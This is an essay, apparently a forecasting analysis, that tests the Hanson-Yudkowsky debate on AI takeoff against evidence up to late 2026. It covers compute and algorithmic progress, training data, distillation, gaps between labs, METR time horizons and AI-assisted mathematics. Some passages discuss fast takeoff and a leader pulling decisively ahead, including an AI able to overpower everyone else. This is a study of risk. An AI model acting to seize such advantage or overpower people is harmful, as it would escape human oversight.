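Modern deep learning is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Neural networks were already an old idea, but AlexNet's creators ran theirs on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. This closely matches Hanson's description of old methods implemented more vigorously.

Spending on compute has risen steeply ever since. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, compute doubles about every six months and grows more than a million-fold in ten years. People who expected a 1996 desktop to be enough would not have predicted this growth.

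Algorithms improved too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined hundreds of published models to see how much less compute later ones needed for the same performance. It estimated that better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, while the compute developers used rose about ten million times. Compute therefore contributed more, seven of the roughly eleven orders of magnitude in the combined gain. The algorithmic share is still large, which raises the question of whether it came from a few insights or from many small ones.

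### Two big changes that needed big computers

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, and the scorer took this as support for Hanson. Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea by taking a small language model with a modern design, replacing its parts one at a time with older versions, and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Replacing everything at once, including the basic architecture, increased it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total factor for small models stayed under 100, far below 22,000.

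Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. Before 2017 the usual design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. At an easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. At a harder level it needed 29 times as much, and at the scale of models from 2017 about 77 times. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trend to the largest models of 2023:

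| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction by DeepMind researchers, who found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the size of the model. Until then, developers had been following advice to put most of their extra compute into larger models. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total saving, and the Transformer and this correction together account for 88%.

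Yudkowsky's view on the number of insights holds up well, since two changes account for most of the gain and the small improvements that Hanson emphasised add up to very little. But the two changes produced such large gains only for developers with enormous computers, which supports Hanson's view on resources. A small team training small models would have gained perhaps 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold it would have gained from Moore's Law. It might not even have recognised the most important insight, because an improvement that is huge at large scale may look modest in a small test.

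The experiments used models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. The two big changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the trends is 25% larger or smaller than measured. The estimates also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and they omit work that keeps large training runs from breaking down. This work may save no compute in a small test, but nobody could train a large model without it. Hanson's thousands of small insights may be part of the unexplained factor or the omitted work.

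Ho and colleagues considered whether algorithms help more at large scale and found the effect negligible. But they compared published models, and later models also tended to be larger. This makes the effect of better algorithms hard to separate from the effect of size, so experiments are better evidence. Ho has since written, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of such changes, or from better data.

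This question also matters for forecasts. The usual model is *C* = *A* · *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. In this model, making algorithms ten times better raises capability as much as using ten times the compute, at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would bring only a limited gain until developers obtained more chips, even if an AI had discovered it.

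### Human text and practice

Better data may have mattered more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of public text collections and the best-known public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people were collecting text from the whole web and using trained filters to choose the most useful parts.

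This strongly supports Hanson's view that content matters, at least for small models. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful selection, because they have room to absorb almost anything. Patel and Han also think better designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. In an earlier essay, *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubted that models had become much better at learning from few examples. He thought developers had mostly given them broader and better data.

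Since about 2024, however, much of the progress has come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. In mathematics and code, a computer can check the result, so nobody has to write an example solution. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned than to learning from existing text. But a model has to succeed sometimes to learn this way. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves, but a language model that writes random characters will almost never produce a working program. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because training on better data had already made them good enough to succeed some of the time.

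Developers also train models on *synthetic data*, text written by other models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, and they consider it an important open question because human text is limited. If synthetic data adds little, one of the main sources of progress will dwindle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that a shortage of data would slow rapid progress but not stop it.

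On present evidence, Hanson was right that a general AI would need enormous amounts of human knowledge to get started. Whether it needs a continuing supply is much less clear. On tasks where a machine can check its own work, Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human skill looks more justified in 2026 than it did when the scorer wrote.

### Proofs from a general model

Mathematics is now the most impressive case. The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in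 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Claude is a general language model that people use for programming and ordinary writing as well as mathematics. Its success fits Yudkowsky's prediction that a machine capable of serious research could also do many other things. It fits poorly with Hanson's view that a mind consists of many modules and that improving one does little for the rest.

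The proof is weaker evidence on the other points. Alpöge guided much of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and then steered towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude itself is the result of very large training runs on a great deal of human writing, which required far more than anything like a desktop computer from 1996.

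### Byrnes's case for a cheaper kind of AI

The evidence so far concerns neural networks of roughly the present kind. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that it is a poor guide, because language models will never become superintelligent and a different kind of AI will. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. Once somebody finds it, he expects one consumer graphics card to be enough to train an AI of human ability from scratch and run it at human speed.

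Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors had needed. People who start operating a new kind of robot get much better at it within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes infers that a simple and very general learning method exists, and that language models rely on huge amounts of compute and engineering because they lack it.

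Byrnes also expects the last stage to be short. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brainlike AI would have to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, and the difficult research would already be done by the time it was clearly useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it. He estimates that going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would be so low that the AI would not have to improve itself to get there.

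This is the best current version of Yudkowsky's view, and the record of compute does not refute it. The brain shows that some physical system can learn in this way, but not that people can find the method with few resources, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years. Billions of people, rather than a single brain, invented science over thousands of years by building on what others had learned, as Hanson argued with his example of clever people in the forest. Byrnes partly answers this with the deaf children of Nicaragua, who created a new sign language with its own grammar without being taught one, which is remarkable but falls far short of inventing computers.

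A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that language models also have a simple core, most of which a 30-page guide could explain, yet the present systems took many years of research to reach. Byrnes replies in a later note that the many improvements came from language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brainlike AI would not share. He also points out that LSTMs and Transformers gain from compute at different rates, so a new design could change the relationship again. That is possible, but the Transformer changed it in favour of large computers, and his argument requires a change in the opposite direction.

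Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, as an example of how an important insight can go undiscovered despite a large reward, and he suggested that its proof might be simple. The existing proof doesn't look simple, although machine-written Lean can be far longer than the ideas behind it. The proof's discovery also counts against his expectation that language models would remain research aids, comparable to a search engine. If they can supply a crucial idea for a problem that people had failed to solve since 1859, they may also help find the learning method that he thinks is missing.

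Part of his argument can be tested. He says that language models will never be able to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If one does, his main premise is wrong, though a method that needs fewer resources might still exist. The clearest evidence in his favour would be a program that starts with no human text to imitate, runs on one graphics card, and learns a language and several unrelated skills from about as much experience as a child has. The absence of such a program is only weak evidence against him, because he expects the new approach to look useless until shortly before it succeeds.

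A slowdown in compute growth would test how much current AI depends on resources. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that growth in training compute will slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reach their limits. When it was published, AI chips already used about 15% of factory capacity, which left room for fewer than three more doublings before the industry needed new factories. Progress in AI might slow two or three years after compute growth does. If progress instead continues at the old rate, better ideas will have contributed more than the record up to 2023 suggests.

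## Whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest

As he was winding up the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality" (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky). Both men could imagine AI improving very quickly, but they disagreed about who would benefit from each improvement. If rivals can copy an improvement, buy it or work it out for themselves, they keep up with whoever found it, and the whole industry speeds up. If it works only inside the system that produced it, the leader also keeps everything it later builds on that improvement, and its lead grows.

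### Incompatible designs or shared standards

Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay where they were made because AI systems would be too different to exchange them. He imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so the two in effect think in different languages. He thought even two copies of the same program would have this problem unless someone designed a language for sharing knowledge. The AI projects he had seen at conferences had so little in common that getting them to exchange plain facts would have taken immense work.

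He thought the same was true of changes to an AI's code. An AI can alter its own code far more easily than it can sell the alteration to an AI built on different code. A new general algorithm might be worth selling, but a buyer able to understand and install it could already do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then. He also doubted that AI projects would want to share. Projects that want different futures and believe the first to finish wins everything have good reason to keep secrets, whereas Engelbart had little reason to keep the mouse from his fellow scientists.

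He expected a small group partly because he believed a well-designed mind would learn a great deal from very little. "A small pool of programmer-teachers" could therefore supply what it needed early on, with a mass of electronic data to follow, and the project would hardly depend on anyone outside it.

Hanson replied that almost every technology starts out in a confusing variety of forms. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people use a new technology, they learn what works, popular designs become hard to displace, and competitors turn to small variations on them. Companies that sell software try much harder to match each other's standards than visionaries at a conference, who may ignore them. Hanson thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can share improvements.

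Yudkowsky thought that even if AIs shared everything with each other, people would be left out, "like a country that no one can invest in". Whether progress stays local to one project therefore matters more for which project wins than for whether people stay in charge.

### Common designs and very large companies

Hanson was right about designs. The leading language models are nearly all Transformers, and when one company finds something important, the others soon have it too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published little about the method, but several other developers had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for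 predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Once a rival knows that something can be done, it can put its effort into finding out how. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, though they move to the richest companies as well as from them.

The small group has not appeared, and so far the frontier has moved steadily away from small teams. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put the industry's investment in AI for the year at about $600 billion. He also lists a public statement on the speed of AI development signed by more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies, which gives some idea of how many people do this work.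 Someone may yet find a cheaper method that works in a basement, as Byrnes expects.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines the results of about 40 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average up to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

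The comparison between closed and *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a similar picture. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models were about three months behind. It put the gap at four months, or 8 points, for the first months of 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The gap is larger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months.

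These figures are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That was above GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old, so the gap could be put at either eight months or five. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both groups and compare those. A rough version of this divides the difference in scores by the rate at which the frontier advances, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year. Kimi K2.6 scored 6.6 points below GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, so by this method it was a little under six months behind. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes GPT-5.5's score.

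Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The two results are compatible, since a few percentage points on a test can take months of work to gain. The time estimates are all in months, which matters for the argument about locality because a project that was escaping from the rest would be years ahead, or its lead would be growing fast.

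The American companies are even closer to each other. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score in Epoch AI's data passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and then to OpenAI again. The margins were about a point, well within the uncertainty. In November 2026, the top two models on the index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Distillation as a leak

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, lets a follower benefit from work it could not afford to do itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000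 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for a difficult answer and can reuse it repeatedly.

People disagree about how much of the gap distillation closes. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, so experiments on what distillation can do are a useful check.

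Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with smaller models trained on its output, a method called distillation. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 71.5% on a test of hard science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The smallest model came much closer to R1 on a mathematics test, scoring 83.9% against R1's 97.3%. Distillation therefore transfers some skills to small models much better than others, and a model that does well on a few tests may be weak elsewhere.

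Distillation requires a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, were enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, which would offset much of a tenfold compute disadvantage but probably not all of it. Followers also have to do their own reinforcement learning, because trial and error teaches a model things that it can't learn from another model's answers.

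Yudkowsky partly anticipated distillation. In 2008 he wrote that as computing power got cheaper, an AI project would find it easier to relearn from shared data than to import the contents of another AI's mind. He saw this as a reason for gains to stay local, but distillation has helped them spread. The AIs' internal concepts may be as incompatible as he expected, but all the AIs can read and write human language, so each can learn a great deal from what another has written.

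Still, a developer that depends on distillation cannot take the lead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The leader can also stop selling access to its best model.

### What separates the leaders from everyone else

The largest difference is in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch also puts Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Rich companies can also test more ideas, and some of the best ideas save more compute as models get larger. Epoch thinks this is why so many important methods, including reasoning models, came from companies that already had the most compute. Tang Jie, the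 head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Revenue could make the advantage last. Anthropic was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and Wiblin expected it and OpenAI together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. Profits from one model can pay for the chips to train the next, and Hanson listed this sort of cumulative advantage among the things that let a leader pull ahead. But customers have alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it made headlines in January 2025.

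US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and Washington announced tighter controls in November 2026. Epoch AI thinks the controls make it unlikely that the gap between the two countries will narrow much within two or three years, although Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, smuggle them or eventually make better ones. The controls also make distillation, another way of catching up, more attractive.

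Outsiders can see only part of the lead because public tests mostly cover released models. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives no score for it. The best AI in existence may therefore be more than four months ahead of open models. Companies have also become secretive about their methods. Epoch AI's data include training compute estimates for several Chinese open models from late 2025, but none for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same months.

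Most of this evidence shows a few companies pulling ahead of the rest, and very little of it suggests that one is pulling ahead of the other leaders. Neither man described quite this outcome. Hanson was right that the leading companies would share designs and stay close. But he had in mind a broad economy of AI developers, and an industry in which only a handful of companies can afford to compete is much more concentrated, which makes a single winner easier to imagine.

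### When a few months would matter

A lead of a few months matters little at today's pace. Customers can wait or use a slightly worse model, and most take longer than a few months to change how they work. The same lead would matter far more if AI research became ten times faster.

Suppose that the leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to speed up its research tenfold. Its nearest rival needs six months to reach the same point. By then the leader has made

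0.5 years × 10 = 5 years

of progress at the old rate. On Epoch's index, six months of progress at 14 points a year comes to 7 points, and five years comes to 70. GPT-5.5 was only 32 points above the GPT-4 of March 2023. In more familiar terms, the rival would be like a company that still had the models of late 2021, before ChatGPT, competing with one that had the models of today.

Whether the gap becomes that large depends on how the rival gets its own speed-up. The table gives the gap in years of progress at the old rate.

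| How the rival speeds up | Gap after six months | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| It can use the leader's AI from the start | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| It first has to build an equally good AI at the old pace | 5 years | 5 years |
| It never speeds up | 5 years | 9.5 years |

In the top row, the rival covers the leader's original six months of progress in about 18 days, so the lead hardly matters. This is Hanson's scenario, in which anyone can buy the tool that speeds up progress. The other rows are much closer to Yudkowsky's scenario, even though the leader started only six months ahead and no project's design was incompatible with the others'.

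Whether the leader pulls far ahead would depend largely on whether it sells access to its AI. At present it has strong reasons to sell, since customers pay for the chips. But the leader can't use the chips that serve customers for its own research, and the faster that research goes, the more it gives up by selling. Epoch AI notes that the richest companies can already run more copies of the best AI to help their own researchers, and expects this to widen their lead in the next few years even if the gap in compute stays the same.

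Training time also slows a follower. In Epoch's example, a rival learns exactly how a new model works on the day of its release but then needs three months to train its own. A leader moving at ten times the usual pace would make another two and a half years of progress in that time. But the leader has to train its models too. If large training runs keep taking three months, the leader may not be able to move ten times faster, and the same delay would limit how far ahead anyone could get.

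## Whether abilities grow smoothly or in jumps

A lead of a few months becomes decisive only if progress speeds up sharply, and the rest of the world can prepare for that only if it has warning. Smooth improvement would provide warning because a weaker version of each important ability would appear first, while jumps might provide none. Hanson used economic history to argue for smooth growth. Since 2018, the best-known case for it has come from machine learning researchers.

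### Christiano's version of the gradual view

Hanson had tied his forecast to brain emulations, and it began to look dated as machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the case for gradual takeoff with his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds".

Christiano expected gradual change, for reasons that don't depend on emulations or growth modes. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still be extremely valuable, so somebody should build and sell that version first. By the time an AI could overpower everyone else, weaker systems would already have transformed the world. This economic argument relies on engineers continually optimising their products for usefulness,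 and so rarely overlooking an enormous improvement that is easy to make. Christiano thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

He used the misleading name "slow takeoff" for one in which world economic output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Size of the economy after ten years |
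|---|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's) | 2.8% | 1.3 times |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |

Suppose output grows by 3%, 12%, 22% and 45% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. The economy has already doubled over the first four years (1.03 × 1.12 × 1.22 × 1.45 = 2.04), so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If the first four figures are instead 3%, 10%, 20% and 40%, output grows only 1.90-fold over those years, and the takeoff is fast. In both cases the world goes from an ordinary year to an annual doubling in four years. Hanson once expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, so even his forecast could count as either slow or fast.

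The researcher Tom Davidson later modelled this kind of gradual takeoff and estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

World output has never clearly failed Christiano's test. Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output and found one case that came close to failing. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, partly because it shrank between 1100 and 1300. The case did not technically count as a failure because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

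Christiano never ruled out the alternative. He gave a fast takeoff a chance of about 30%.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, studied how often technologies have improved in sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends, including building heights, book prices and the strength of explosives. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years of ordinary progress the record represented. They called it a discontinuity if it represented at least ten years, and a large one if it represented more than a hundred. They called a discontinuity robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

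Explosives show how the measure works. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every 500 years, that much progress would have taken more than 5,000 years.

The group found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years of progress. About 32% of the trends contained a large jump, and large jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends had no substantial jumps. Chess programs improved so steadily that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out, and AlexNet was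 only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition.

Some of the jumps came from smooth trends that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean and so did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft improved in speed and range until 1919, when one flew the roughly 1,600 miles across and raised the record about fourfold at once. The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in 1957, because an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to go that far. Grace points out that someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this.

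The size of a jump also depends on the curve drawn through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve whose growth rate rises over time, which fits the earlier ships better.

These results make a jump in AI somewhat unlikely but not far-fetched. If one comes, it should be taken seriously because it may mark the start of faster progress. Of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity.

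### The exchange of 2021 and the Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2021, mostly in a long online chat. Yudkowsky doubted that smooth curves would help anyone at the time. In hindsight, people can usually find a quantity that rose steadily, but it may not be the one they cared about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while a rise from 66 to 200 at the same rate transforms society.

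Yudkowsky also thought the important inventions had no predecessor that was nearly as good. His examples were the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that worked at all rather than a larger version of one that didn't, and Bitcoin. Nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year earlier with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answered with chess engines, ships and computers, which had improved gradually. Both men could always produce another example, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had done in 2008.

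Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed on that would resolve soon. The best they found was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem.

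No AI had yet reached a gold-medal score when Epoch AI previewed the July 2025 contest. Later that month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results, and Christiano accepted that he had lost the bet. His more confident forecast held up, because each system solved five of the six problems but failed on the last and hardest.

By Christiano's scoring, Yudkowsky earned one *bit* of credit, because he had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had (log₂(16/8) = 1). An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was close to Yudkowsky's 84%. Odds of 100 to 1 would require about seven independent wins like Yudkowsky's.

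Even two to one may be too generous. Neither man had studied the question for long, and both thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano wrote beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extend, so the result would be weak evidence about his main claim, which concerns crowded and profitable fields. Still, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a fast takeoff, perhaps from 30% to 50%, though by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

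### Task lengths and capability scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the most widely used record of progress since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they need sets the length of each task. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

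chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model spends on them, which is usually much shorter.

From 2019 to early 2025, an exponential curve fitted these horizons far better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Growth has since sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August because of much larger training runs. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours, so there had been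 no very large jump.

The next surprise was in the other direction. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that pace. The record therefore looks like a curve that has steepened, and a forecast that extended the old trend would have been far too low.

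The curve is least reliable at its top end, where a jump would matter most, because a test that a model has nearly finished cannot show whether its gain was steady or enormous. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR warned that the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally, Understanding AI reported. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected an error in its model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but barely changed older ones. By May it considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable.

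METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Models still did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none clearly useful.

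The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the early growth in horizons may reflect the choice to measure tasks in human time more than improvement in the models.

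The estimated pace of improvement seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. But the trend was measured on tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the trends implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was also growing, so AI may be improving more gradually at real work than on the tests.

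The question of whether abilities grow smoothly or in jumps also applies to indexes that combine many tests. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on one such index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and thought it equally consistent with one substantial jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the graph includes so few models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

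### The mathematics of 2026

Between May and November 2026, AI went from rarely settling a well-known open problem to settling several in a month. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

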